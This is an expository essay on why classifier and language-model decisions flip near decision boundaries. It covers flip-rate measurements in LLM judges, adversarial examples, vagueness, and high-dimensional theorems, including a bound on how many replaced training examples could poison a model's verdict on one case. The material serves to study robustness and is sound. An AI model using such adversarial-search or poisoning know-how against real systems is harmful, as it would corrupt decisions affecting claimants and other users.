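# Unstable decisions near boundaries: whether they are unavoidable, and how far to trust a model's verdict

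## Decisions, boundaries and kinds of small change

A decision is unstable when a change that should not matter reverses it. Researchers have studied such reversals in image classifiers since about 2013, and more recently in language models that settle complaints, screen applicants or grade other models' work. Both kinds of system pose much the same puzzle, because they are right most of the time yet change their answers when the input barely changes.

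For example, a person might apply for housing benefit with a form that gives their rent, income and household size and ends with "Hope you can sort this out soon." A language model refuses the claim. The claimant changes only the last sentence, to "I would be grateful for a prompt decision", and sends the form again. This time the model grants the claim.

That claim is invented, but lending offers a real counterpart. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B, a Google model from 2025, two versions of a loan application, one in casual English and one in formal English. Both listed the same income (197,930 dollars), credit score and purpose, which was a holiday. The model rejected the casual version and described the holiday as a warning sign in its written reasoning. When it approved the formal version, it described the holiday as minor compared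 with the applicant's finances.

But the model answered only once for each version, so we cannot tell from this pair alone whether tone made the difference. The model might have given different answers to two identical applications. The evidence for tone comes from all 1,490 pairs, in which the model approved the formal version 4.4 percentage points more often, far more than chance would explain. Whether tone decided this applicant's loan is a separate question, and we need to define some terms to ask it precisely.

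### Scores, thresholds and margins

A classifier takes an input and returns one answer from a fixed list. Most classifiers first compute a numerical score. For a yes-or-no decision, the classifier compares the score $s(x)$ of input $x$ with a threshold $t$, and answers yes if $s(x) \ge t$ and no otherwise. With more than two options, it computes a score for each and returns the option with the highest score.

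The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer changes from one option to another, here those with $s(x) = t$. The margin is a case's distance from that boundary. It can be measured in the score, as $|s(x) - t|$, or in the input, as the length of the shortest change $r$ that makes the answer at $x + r$ differ from the answer at $x$. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) uses the input definition. If the score is linear, $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the two margins are proportional, and the input margin is $|s(x) - t| / \lVert w \rVert$. A neural network has no such fixed ratio. Its score can rise from 0.05 to 0.95 over a very small change in the input, so a verdict that looks confident may be very close to the boundary.

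Somebody also has to choose the threshold $t$. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) audited systems that assign remedies to complaints against US financial firms. One of them returns a probability for each remedy, and Priest set its threshold for paying money so that it paid as often as another system did. A different payment rate would have put different complaints near the threshold.

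A flip is a change of verdict caused by a change of input, wording or run that should not matter. The flip rate is the share of cases, or of tested variants of one case, in which the verdict changes. For $N$ identical runs on one case, Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, defines it as

$$FR = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{\text{tie}})}{N},$$

the fraction of runs that depart from the majority answer. If 43 runs out of 50 favour A and 7 favour B, the flip rate is 14%. Priest counts differently, asking how often two versions of a case disagree with each other, and on that measure the same 43–7 split comes to about 24%. Neither number is wrong, but nobody should compare them.

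The choice of cases matters as much as the formula. Yagubyan picked pairs of answers that were close in quality. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) paired each of its yes-or-no legal questions with the US city for which the model's answer was least certain. Both choices make instability easier to detect and give higher rates than a random sample of everyday cases would.

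### Four kinds of change

Repeating a run can change the answer even when the input stays the same, because language models usually pick each word by a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature controls the draw, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely word. Yagubyan found that flips became rarer at zero but did not disappear, and suggests rounding error and the way servers batch requests as causes.

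Random noise changes the input without any aim. In an image, it adds a small random number to every pixel. The closest equivalent in text is random typing errors.

A meaning-preserving edit changes the form of a text but not its content, for example by paraphrasing it, rearranging its layout or reordering the options. Someone has to judge whether the edit altered anything relevant, which is harder than it sounds.

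A searched change is chosen to reverse the model's verdict. A person or program finds it by trying variants until one works, or by using the model's gradient (how fast the score changes with each number in the input) to work out the quickest way across the boundary. The result is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly and on purpose so that the model gets it wrong or changes its answer.

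Passing one of these tests is weak evidence of passing the others. A model with no randomness always returns the same verdict on the same form, so its flip rate under repetition is zero wherever its boundary lies, but rewording a sentence could still reverse the verdict.

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) separated the effect of rewording from that of repetition in language models that judge text. They gave each item to a model four times, twice under one instruction and twice under a reworded one, and compared agreement across wordings with agreement across repeats. Agreement was lower across wordings on all four tasks. They point out that a model that already contradicts itself on identical prompts has little agreement left to lose, so it can look insensitive to wording when it is only noisy. For this reason, they do not interpret results where agreement across repeats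 is below 0.90. However, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested three frontier models on clinical cases and could not statistically distinguish flips under paraphrase from flips under repetition.

The gap between random noise and search is much wider, and geometry explains it. Suppose the boundary near $x$ is flat and lies at distance $\epsilon$. A searched change heads straight for it and needs length $\epsilon$. A random change spreads its length over all $n$ directions, and only a sliver of it points toward the boundary. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved that noise taken evenly from a ball of radius $\delta$ around $x$ crosses the boundary with probability at most

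$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers, so $n = 3{,}072$. For noise of radius five times the distance to the boundary, the bound on the probability of crossing it is about $3 \times 10^{-28}$. At ten times the distance, the bound is one in ten million. According to Fawzi and colleagues, when the boundary is nearly flat, a change in a random direction has to be roughly $\sqrt{n}$ times as long as the shortest change that crosses it, or about 55 times as long for these images. But an attacker who can search within a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change only about ten times as long as the shortest one.

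Trained networks show the same pattern less clearly. Sutton and colleagues trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart. For the median pair, a search found changes that flipped the network's decision on about 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of these images. When the random changes were up to five times as long as the one the search had found, at least one of the 2,000 flipped the decision on 2.6% of images. At up to ten times the length, this rose to 41%. The bound for a flat boundary would allow far fewer hits at ten times the length, around 0.02%, so either real boundaries curve or the search had missed the shortest change that works. Still, a tester who relied on moderate random noise would have passed nearly all of these images as stable.

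Small changes to text can also alter a decision. Priest had language models rewrite each complaint in 36 styles. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, gave different verdicts on paying money for only 3.8% of pairs of styles, but for 14.6% of complaints the 36 styles did not all get the same verdict. A complainant who could try all 36 and submit the best one would be searching for a wording that gets a better verdict.

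If no change of length $\epsilon$ can flip a deterministic model's decision on some input, then random noise of that length can't flip it either. This guarantee is narrow, because a paraphrase may replace most of the characters in a text, which puts it far outside any guarantee about small edits.

A model can be stable and still be wrong. One that refuses every claim never flips, and a judge that makes the same mistake under both wordings gets a perfect score from Bellibatlu and colleagues, by design. A useful test therefore includes changes that should affect the decision. The *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) pairs its paraphrases and layout changes with edits that should reverse the verdict, and Priest added a documented bank error with a financial loss to some complaints. All three systems Priest tested responded at least 49 times more strongly to relevant facts than to writing style.

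### How small is small?

To call a change small, one needs a distance. An image is a list of numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1, so two images differ by a list of differences $r_1, \dots, r_n$. Most work on images uses one of two summaries of that list:

$$\lVert r \rVert_\infty = \max_i |r_i|, \qquad \lVert r \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i r_i^2}.$$

The size of a change to an image can be measured by the largest change to any pixel value or by Euclidean distance, and the two can rank the same changes in opposite orders. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03 gives a largest change of 0.03 and a Euclidean distance of about 1.7, while changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives 1 on both measures. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) also considers the number of altered pixels, and the strength of its theorems about high dimension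 depends heavily on the distance chosen. All three measures are stand-ins for what a human eye would notice, though fairly good ones for images.

There is no agreed way to measure the distance between two texts. Changing one letter turns "the claimant is not in work" into "the claimant is now in work", which reverses the meaning. "The claimant has no job" states the same fact as the original but shares few of its words. A count of edited characters would wrongly treat the reversed sentence as closer to the original than the paraphrase. *TextBugger* (2018), an early method for attacking text classifiers, reported edit distance, a measure of overlap and Euclidean distance between word vectors, but warned that none of them guarantees that the meaning survives. It added a measure of semantic similarity, which compares numerical summaries of the two texts. Another neural network produces those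 summaries, so the distance depends on which network is used. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) adds the condition that the edited text should not look suspicious, and acknowledges that this varies with context. A sentence that would pass in a kindergartner's homework might look suspicious in an academic paper.

Whether a rewrite changes anything that should matter is itself a judgement, and two competent checkers can disagree about it. Priest had two language models from outside the audit check whether rewrites had changed anything material. One flagged 3.3% of them and the other 11.7%. Their agreement was 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is low partly because material changes are rare. Still, the flips did not come mainly from altered facts, since GPT-4o-mini's decisions differed almost as often among the rewrites that passed the check.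 Bellibatlu and colleagues reduce the problem by rewording only the instruction and leaving the item untouched, so a person needs to check only twenty templates.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Write $h(x)$ for the model's verdict on $x$, $c(x)$ for the correct verdict, and $x'$ for the changed input. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in circulation, which differ in what they compare $h(x')$ with:

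- Prediction change: $h(x') \ne h(x)$. The verdict moves, whether or not it was right.
- Error region: $h(x') \ne c(x')$. The model misjudges the new input by the new input's own correct verdict.
- Corrupted instance: $h(x') \ne c(x)$. The new input does not get the verdict that the original deserved.

Suppose the law grants a benefit to any resident with a low income, but a model has learned from its training data to require a bank account as well. A small change alters one of these three facts.

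| Change | Model's verdict | Correct verdict | Prediction change | Error region | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible claimant closes bank account | grant → refuse | grant → grant | yes | yes | yes |
| Eligible claimant with an account moves abroad | grant → refuse | grant → refuse | yes | no | yes |
| Resident without an account drops to a low income | refuse → refuse | refuse → grant | no | yes | no |
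| Eligible claimant without an account opens one | refuse → grant | grant → grant | yes | no | no |

The model's verdict correctly changes when the claimant moves abroad, but the case still counts as an adversarial example under two of the definitions. The verdict also changes when the claimant opens an account, and that change corrects a mistake.

The two definitions can give very different results. Diochnos and colleagues analyzed rules that require every item on a checklist, with all inputs equally likely. Changing the verdict of a model whose list has $k$ items takes an average of $k/2 + 2^{-k}$ altered facts. If the model requires 20 items and the law requires only 2 of those, the model looks robust because changing its verdict takes about ten altered facts on average, but reaching an input that it gets wrong takes an average of three at most. A model with exactly the right list makes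 no errors, so it cannot be attacked under the error-region definition, but the prediction-change definition still counts every reversal, including the correct ones.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) notes that the definitions nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the changes are too small to alter the correct verdict. That covers most work on images, but not a claimant whose income is a pound below the limit, because a small rise could change the correct verdict. In practice, researchers usually cannot measure error-region failures because nobody has labelled the changed inputs, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) observes.

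A flip is a change in prediction between two inputs that deserve the same verdict. If there are only two options and one is correct, exactly one of the two predictions is wrong, but the flip does not show which. If the case is contestable, meaning that informed people reasonably differ on it, there may be no correct verdict $c(x)$.

Three questions determine whether a refused claimant should worry about this. Does every yes-or-no rule have cases that a small change can flip? How many of the cases people actually bring are among them? Does a flip show that the original verdict was wrong?

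## Why every yes-or-no rule has cases that flip

Any rule that sometimes answers yes and sometimes no will give opposite answers to two nearly identical inputs. The proof holds however the rule works and however accurate it is, as long as an unbroken path joins any two points in the space of inputs. Mathematicians call such a space path-connected.

Take an input $a$ that gets a yes and an input $b$ that gets a no, and follow a path from one to the other. Ask for the rule's answer at the halfway point. If it is yes, the answer must change somewhere in the second half, and if it is no, somewhere in the first. Keep that half and repeat. After $k$ rounds, the two ends of the remaining stretch still get different answers. If the path is a straight line, the distance between them is

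$$\frac{\lVert a - b \rVert_2}{2^k}.$$

Two CIFAR-10 images are never more than about 55 apart in Euclidean distance, so halving the distance between two images with opposite verdicts twenty times leaves a pair that still has opposite verdicts but is at most about 0.00005 apart. More halvings bring the pair arbitrarily close together.

Text has no halfway points, but a chain of small edits can connect any two texts. Suppose a model grants one 200-word application and refuses another of the same length. Changing the first into the second one word at a time produces a chain that starts with a grant and ends with a refusal, so at least one single-word edit must turn a grant into a refusal. A tester can find such an edit in eight queries by repeatedly halving the chain. The same argument applies to stored images, because each of the 3,072 values usually has only 256 levels. A chain of at most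 783,360 one-level steps therefore connects any two such images.

Many texts in the middle of the word chain would be nonsense. A tester could instead change one whole fact or sentence at a time, so that every version reads like a real application. The argument still works, but the steps are larger.

If the model answers partly at random, the probability of each verdict has to change along the chain, but no single edit has to reverse the verdict outright. For example, if the chance of a grant falls from 95% to 5% over 200 edits, at least one edit must lower it by 0.45 percentage points or more.

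In *Decision Potential Surface*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025) define a language model's decision boundary as the prompts for which its two most likely outputs are equally probable. They base the margin on the gap between the logarithms of those two probabilities. With text, an exact tie may never occur. The boundary then lies between two neighbouring prompts, and following the word chain still finds it.

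### Vague words and bright lines

Philosophers have known the chain argument since the fourth century BC as the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for heap. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains do not make a heap either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) also gives a "line-drawing" version that uses the same logic as the word chain. If the first item in a series is not a heap and the last is, some item must be the first heap.

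Suppose a housing benefit depends on whether the claimant is "in hardship", and an official must answer yes or no for every weekly amount left after rent, from £50 to £5,000, penny by penny. If the official says yes at £50 and no at £5,000, the answer must change between two amounts a penny apart, though nobody would say that a penny decides whether someone is in hardship.

Philosophers disagree about what happens at that penny, and so about whether a reversed verdict means someone made a mistake. On the epistemic theory, "hardship" has an exact limit that nobody can discover. Two officials who disagree about a borderline claimant can't both be right, but we may never know which one is wrong. Supervaluationists hold that every way of making the word precise has a cut-off, but that no particular penny is the cut-off. Diana Raffman's theory allows several equally permissible stopping places.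 In her example, a competent speaker can stop calling ballerinas "old" at 33, at 32 or at 31.5. If she is right, the two officials can disagree without either being wrong.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes vagueness from ambiguity, where a word has several separate meanings. Ambiguity is easier to fix because whoever writes the rule can say which meaning applies. For example, "harmful" could refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. But even after they choose emotional harm, the word is still vague, and it is often unclear whether a particular case counts.

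Lawmakers often replace a vague word with a number. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court barred the death penalty for crimes committed before age 18. Christopher Simmons had committed a murder at 17. The majority reasoned that young people are less mature, more open to pressure and less settled in character, but none of these traits changes suddenly at 18. The Court acknowledged that the line was subject to "the objections always raised against categorical rules", but noted that society already uses 18 for many purposes. Justice O'Connor raised one of those objections in dissent, arguing that at least some 17-year-old murderers are mature enough to deserve the penalty.

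A vague standard also draws a line, but a less visible one. Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, discusses American jurors who must decide whether a reckless killing was manslaughter or showed the "extreme indifference" that makes it murder. Courts ordinarily don't tell them what sentence each verdict carries. Kolber compares this to lining up a hundred women by height and asking where "tall" begins, without saying why the answer is needed. Some people would pick the tallest 10% and others the tallest 40%. A fixed cutoff, such as age 18, may fit its purpose badly, but it is the same for every defendant, and describing a case differently doesn't change which side of it the defendant's age falls on.

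### Buridan's principle

So far, we have assumed that the rule gives an answer immediately. In *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport (2012) asks whether a physical device can always produce an answer in time. The name comes from an old story about an ass that starves halfway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

The bales are at positions 0 and 1, and $A_t(x)$ is the ass's position at time $t$ if it started at $x$. An ass that reaches a bale stays there, so $A_t(0) = 0$ and $A_t(1) = 1$. Lamport assumes that physical systems are continuous, so a small enough change in the starting point makes only a small change in the position at time $t$. Then $A_t(x)$ cannot jump from 0 to 1 as $x$ increases, so there is a range of starting points from which the ass has not reached either bale by time $t$. This holds for any $t$, including one long enough for the ass to starve.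 In general, no continuous device can guarantee a discrete choice from a continuous range of inputs within a fixed time.

*On the Glitch Phenomenon* (Lamport and Palais, 2017; first circulated in 1976) reaches the same conclusion from connectedness. If a device's output depends continuously on its input, and a path joins any two inputs, then a path also joins any two outputs. Any path from "yes before the deadline" to "no before the deadline" passes through an output that is still undecided at the deadline, so some input must leave the device undecided then.

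The principle also implies that a decision near a boundary can take longer. Computer engineers met this problem when a processor had to check whether another device had sent a signal. If the signal was still changing, a wire could carry 2.5 volts in a system where 0 volts meant zero and 5 volts meant one, and some circuits would read it as a zero and others as a one. Designers now allow a little more time before the processor acts. The probability that a well-designed circuit is still undecided falls exponentially with the time allowed, so a short wait makes failure negligible. Lamport accepts that no experiment could show that a decision takes unlimited time, but in practice a few decisions may take far longer than usual.

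A language model reading a typed form largely escapes this delay. Computers can make most of their decisions on time because they read each bit only after its voltage has settled near one of two values, and the model's input text is made of such bits. A classifier that always performs the same number of calculations takes the same time on every case, so its speed doesn't indicate which cases were close. The difficulty of choosing between discrete options may already have arisen earlier, when a camera turned light into numbers or a claimant had to decide which box to tick.

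### Scores, lotteries and "don't know"

A rule can avoid sudden reversals by giving graded outcomes instead of yes-or-no ones. *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (Kolber, 2016) compares a graded rule to a dimmer switch, where a small turn of the knob makes a small change in the light. Suppose a housing benefit pays £100 a week up to an income limit and nothing above it. A claimant one pound over the limit loses the full £100. If the payment instead falls by 50p for each pound over the limit, the same claimant loses 50p. Tapering the payment also reduces the harm from setting the limit slightly too high or too low.

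But some outcomes can't be divided. A court must either evict a tenant or not. If an official must grant every claim that scores at least 0.5, a claim at 0.501 is granted and one at 0.499 is denied, so the abrupt change still occurs when someone acts on the score.

Katz and Sandroni (2021), in *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality*, doubt that most borderline cases can be ranked. They borrow an example from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, who compares 1,000 people scattered around Hyde Park with six angry people shouting outside a government building. Both are borderline crowds. Adding a seventh person to the second group makes it more of a crowd than it was, but not clearly more of a crowd than the first group, even if the two seemed equal before. If cases can't be ranked, a score of 0.6 may reflect how someone chose to combine size, density and mood more than how close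 the group is to being a crowd. This is a serious problem for grading legal concepts, but a much smaller one for income, which is already a number.

A lottery can make a yes-or-no decision less sensitive to rewording, but identical cases can then get different verdicts. Suppose an office refuses every claim that scores below 0.45, grants every claim above 0.55, and raises the chance of a grant steadily in between. An edit that moves the score by 0.001 changes that chance by at most one percentage point. Two identical forms that score 0.5 will get different verdicts half the time. The office could prevent this by fixing the draw for each form in advance, but the rule would then be deterministic again, and some one-word edit would reverse the verdict.

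The model could also answer "don't know" near the line and refer the case to a person. This replaces one boundary with two, one between yes and "don't know" and one between "don't know" and no, and some cases will fall near each. Philosophers who add a third category to solve the sorites have the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness gives the example of twilight, which is the borderline between day and night but has no clear beginning itself. Lamport makes a similar point about a driver who resolves to stop at a railway crossing whenever he can't decide if it is safe to cross, since the driver still has to decide whether he can decide.

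Even so, the extra boundary can help. A small edit near the line now turns a grant into a referral rather than a refusal, as long as no single edit can move the score across the whole "don't know" band. If the band runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and one word can move the score by 0.3, the model can still go straight from yes to no. Whether the band is worthwhile depends on what a referral costs and who receives it.

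### Relevant and irrelevant crossings

All these arguments show that some small change reverses the verdict, but not that the change is one that should be ignored. To see the difference, split an application into its relevant facts $r$, such as rent and income, and everything else $q$, such as tone and layout. Consider a rule that uses only the facts:

$$f(r, q) = g(r).$$

Changing $q$ alone never changes this rule's verdict. The rule still has a boundary, which a claimant might cross by earning one pound more. But if we edit a granted application step by step until it is refused, the step that reverses the verdict always changes a relevant fact.

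A decision flips, in the sense used here, when it changes because of something the rule was not meant to respond to, such as a more polite closing sentence. A change caused by a relevant fact is not a flip, though the result may be harsh and the claimant can fairly object to where the limit lies or how much they lose by passing it. Nothing so far shows that flips in this sense are unavoidable.

Income is relevant to the decision, though a single penny may be too little to matter, whereas politeness is irrelevant in any amount. If a penny shouldn't matter, the sorites argument does show that every such yes-or-no rule reverses its verdict over something that shouldn't matter. But a better model could learn to ignore politeness, while no model could give both answers along a scale of incomes without changing its answer somewhere.

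Language models read $r$ and $q$ from the same text, and their scores can depend on both. In the simplest case, the score is $g(r) + h(q)$. If wording can add or subtract at most 0.02, rewording can reverse the verdict only when $g(r)$ is within 0.02 of the threshold. Real models may not fit this form, because the effect of wording can depend on the facts. A lender might also argue that careless writing is evidence about the applicant, in which case style would belong in $r$.

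How much this matters depends on how many real cases lie near the boundary, which we can't learn from a proof that needs only one pair of neighbouring inputs. Lamport describes the same uncertainty about how often drivers hesitate at a railway crossing until a train hits them. The probability is very small, but nobody knows whether that means once in an eon or once a year.

The path in the proof may also pass through inputs that never occur. A straight line between a photograph of a cat and one of a truck consists of blends of the two images, which few people would submit. If real inputs fall into separate groups with a gap between them, a rule can put its entire boundary in the gap, where no real case comes near it. Computer memory relies on such a gap between voltages. Incomes have no such gap, because people can earn almost any amount on either side of a limit.

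Even without a gap, cases near a boundary may be rare. If weekly incomes were spread evenly between £0 and £1,000, only 0.2% of claimants would be within £1 of a £300 limit. But that calculation involves a single number, and it may not apply to photographs, since even a small one contains thousands.

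## How high dimension can put most cases near a boundary

Suppose a decision depends on a single number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the threshold is 0.5. Only 2% of cases lie within 0.01 of the threshold. Now let the decision depend on the average of 3,072 such numbers, as many as a CIFAR-10 image contains. High and low values mostly cancel, so the average is usually close to 0.5, and about 94.5% of cases fall within 0.01 of the threshold. In those cases, raising or lowering every number by 0.01, whichever moves the average toward the threshold, would reverse the decision.

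A rule that used only the first number would also put most inputs near its boundary. The boundary would be 0.25 away from an input on average, while two random inputs are typically about 22.6 apart in Euclidean distance. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost all points lie close to any set that is not very small, a fact mathematicians call concentration of measure. So if neither the "yes" region nor the "no" region is very small, almost every input is close to both.

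### Near every equator

The surface of a ball is the simplest example. A point on a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions is a list of $n$ numbers whose squares add up to 1. The squares average $1/n$, so a typical number has a size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.018 in 3,072. We can treat the first number as the point's height above the equator. Much of an ordinary globe's surface is far from the equator, but in 3,072 dimensions nearly all of the surface lies in a thin band around the equator. Any direction could be "up", so the same is true of every other equator.

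Now take the lower half of the sphere and widen it by a distance $\epsilon$ along the surface. According to a bound that Shafahi and colleagues use, the widened half leaves out at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\,\exp\left(-\frac{(n-1)\,\epsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

of the surface. For $n = 3$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this comes to 0.62, which is no help, because the half-sphere left out only 0.5 before anyone widened it. (The exact figure is 0.45.) For $n = 3{,}072$, the same widening leaves out at most $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$, or about one point in 7.4 million. Two random points on this sphere are usually about 1.57 apart, so 0.1 is a short step.

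### A boundary of any shape

Real classifiers don't divide their inputs along an equator, but Shafahi and colleagues showed that no other shape of boundary does much better at keeping inputs away from it. In their setting, every input lies on the sphere and belongs to one of several classes, and the classifier labels every point. The proof has four steps.

1. Choose a class $c$ whose label covers at most half of the sphere. With two classes, at least one qualifies. All the points with other labels then cover at least half.
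2. Widen that other region by $\epsilon$. An isoperimetric inequality gives the least amount by which a set of a given size must grow, and on the sphere, no set that covers at least half grows less than a half-sphere does. The widened region therefore leaves out at most the share given above. Call that share $\delta$.
3. The points it leaves out are the "safe" ones. They have label $c$, and no point within $\epsilon$ of them has a different label.
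4. Members of class $c$ may crowd into some parts of the sphere. Let $V_c$ be the highest density of the class, as a multiple of the density it would have if it covered the whole sphere evenly. The chance that a random member of the class is safe is at most $V_c\,\delta$.

So with probability at least

$$1 - V_c\,\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\,\exp\left(-\frac{(n-1)\,\epsilon^2}{2}\right),$$

a random member of class $c$ is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within $\epsilon$.

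For example, suppose two classes each fill half of the sphere evenly, so that $V_c = 2$, and a classifier gets every point right. In 3,072 dimensions, at most about one input in 3.7 million is safe from a change of 0.1. A change of 0.056 is enough to leave no more than 1% of inputs safe. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 numbers, 0.008 is enough. The bound doesn't depend on how the classifier works or how it was trained, so a better network can't avoid it.

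The bound depends on the data only through $V_c$, which can be large enough to make it vacuous. If one class lies entirely more than 0.1 above the equator and the other entirely more than 0.1 below it, $V_c$ exceeds 7.4 million and the bound no longer rules anything out. This is correct, because a classifier that cuts at the equator is safe on such data.

### Pixels between 0 and 1

Images are closer to points in a cube, because each of their $n$ values lies between 0 and 1. No simple shape grows least in a cube, so Shafahi and colleagues used the result for the normal distribution. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains that the sets that grow least under that distribution are half-spaces, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary.

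To get from one to the other, pass each normally distributed number through $\Phi$, the function that gives the probability of a smaller value. The result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The slope of $\Phi$ is never more than $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so this step shrinks every distance by a factor of at least $\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 2.5. A set that fills at least half the cube therefore leaves out at most $1 - \Phi(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\epsilon)$ when widened by a Euclidean distance $\epsilon$. With $U_c$ for the highest density of class $c$, the probability that a random member is misclassified or has an adversarial example within $\epsilon$ is at least

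$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

The theorem in the original paper has $-2\pi\epsilon^2$ in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected to $-\pi\epsilon^2$. The error is in the last line of the proof, where the formula for the tail of the normal distribution lacks a factor of one half. At $\epsilon = 1$ and $U_c = 1$, the correction raises the safe share from 0.03% to 0.69%. The printed version can't be right in general, because if we cut a 3,072-dimensional cube in half perpendicular to its long diagonal and extend one half by a distance of 2, the extended half leaves out about $2 \times 10^{-12}$ of the cube, twice what the printed formula allows.

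Even the corrected bound is strong for classes that fill the cube. If two classes each fill half of it, at most 1.4% of inputs are safe from a change of length 1, which is less than a twentieth of the typical distance between two inputs. But the peak density $U_c$ is extremely sensitive to how much of each pixel's range the class fills. For a class that fills only the middle 90% of every pixel's range, $U_c$ is above $10^{140}$, and the bound gives no information until $\epsilon$ reaches about 10. Whether the theorem applies to photographs therefore depends mostly on $U_c$.

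The bound is also weak when an attacker may change every pixel but only by a capped amount, such as 0.03. The formula is the same, with $\epsilon$ as the cap, and it doesn't include $n$, so extra dimensions don't help the attacker. For example, suppose a classifier looks only at the first pixel value and answers yes above 0.5. The attacker can move that value by at most 0.03, so 94% of evenly spread inputs are safe, however many pixels the image has. Shafahi and colleagues point out that sets like this nearly match their bound, so a better proof could improve it only slightly.

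A classifier that averages all the pixels does far worse under the same cap. The attacker can shift the average by almost six of its standard deviations, which reverses practically every verdict. So with capped changes, instability depends on how the classifier works, though having many classes makes some of it unavoidable. Shafahi and colleagues' tighter formula implies that, with 1,000 evenly filled classes, an attacker capped at 0.03 can change the verdict on at least 23% of some class, compared with 6% for two classes.

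They also consider an attacker who can change a few values by any amount. If two classes each fill half of a 3,072-dimensional cube, changing 136 values is enough to move 99% of inputs into the other class.

### Starting from a mistake

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proves a theorem about classifiers on any space where measure concentrates. The theorem uses the space's concentration function $\alpha(b)$, which is the largest share of the space that can lie more than $b$ away from a set covering at least half of it. If the classifier's error rate is greater than $\alpha(b_1)$ and $\alpha(b_2)$ is at most $\gamma$, then at least $1 - \gamma$ of all inputs lie within $b_1 + b_2$ of an input the classifier gets wrong.

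Suppose the inputs within $b_1$ of a mistake made up half the space or less. The remaining inputs would then make up at least half, so widening that remaining set by $b_1$ would leave out at most $\alpha(b_1)$. The mistakes fill more of the space than that, so the widened set would include one. Some input in the remaining set would then be within $b_1$ of a mistake, which contradicts how we chose the set. So more than half of the inputs lie within $b_1$ of a mistake, and widening the set of those inputs by $b_2$ leaves out at most $\gamma$.

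If inputs are spread evenly over the sphere in 3,072 dimensions and a classifier gets 1% of them wrong, at least 99% of inputs lie within a distance of 0.104 of a mistake. Cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold, to one in a million, raises that bound by only about 40%, to 0.145.

Many spaces concentrate in this way, including balls, cubes, normal distributions and the set of all orderings of a list. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses the concentration of rotations to show that untrained image networks with random weights have adversarial examples.

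Mahloujifar and colleagues also cover lists of $n$ independent entries, where distance is the number of entries changed. This is the closest they come to a form or a text. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of such lists, then 99% of lists are within about $3\sqrt{n}$ changes of one it gets wrong. That means changing up to 31 answers on a form with 100, which is a large change, but only up to 304 entries in a list of 10,000, or about 3%. The result assumes independent entries, and the words in an application depend heavily on each other, so it doesn't carry over directly to language models.

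Training data may fit the assumption better, because researchers often treat training examples as independent draws. Suppose a deterministic training method, given a million random examples, has a 1% chance of producing a model that misjudges a particular case. Mahloujifar and colleagues' theorem implies that an attacker who sees all the examples could raise that chance to 99% by replacing about 3,035 of them, even if every replacement has the correct label.

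In an appendix, they drop the requirement that the classifier make mistakes and count any change of verdict. The classifier only has to give more than one verdict reasonably often. If no verdict covers more than 99% of inputs on the same 3,072-dimensional sphere, at least 99% of inputs lie within 0.112 of a different verdict.

### Images from a generator

All of these results assume something about how inputs fill a space, and photographs plainly don't fill a cube evenly. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume instead that a generator makes the images. It takes $d$ normally distributed random numbers and turns them into a picture. It is also smooth, so that moving the random numbers by a distance $t$ changes the image by at most $Lt$ for some constant $L$. If no verdict covers more than half of the images, the share of images within $\eta$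 of a different verdict is at least

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\,e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}.$$

For $\eta = 2L$, this is 83%. If we scale the images so that their average length matches that of the random numbers, a typical image has a length of at least $\sqrt{d-1}$. For $L = 1$, the change is then about 20% of the image's length when $d = 100$, and 2% when $d = 10{,}000$. The relative size of the change depends on how many independent ways the images can vary, not on the number of pixels.

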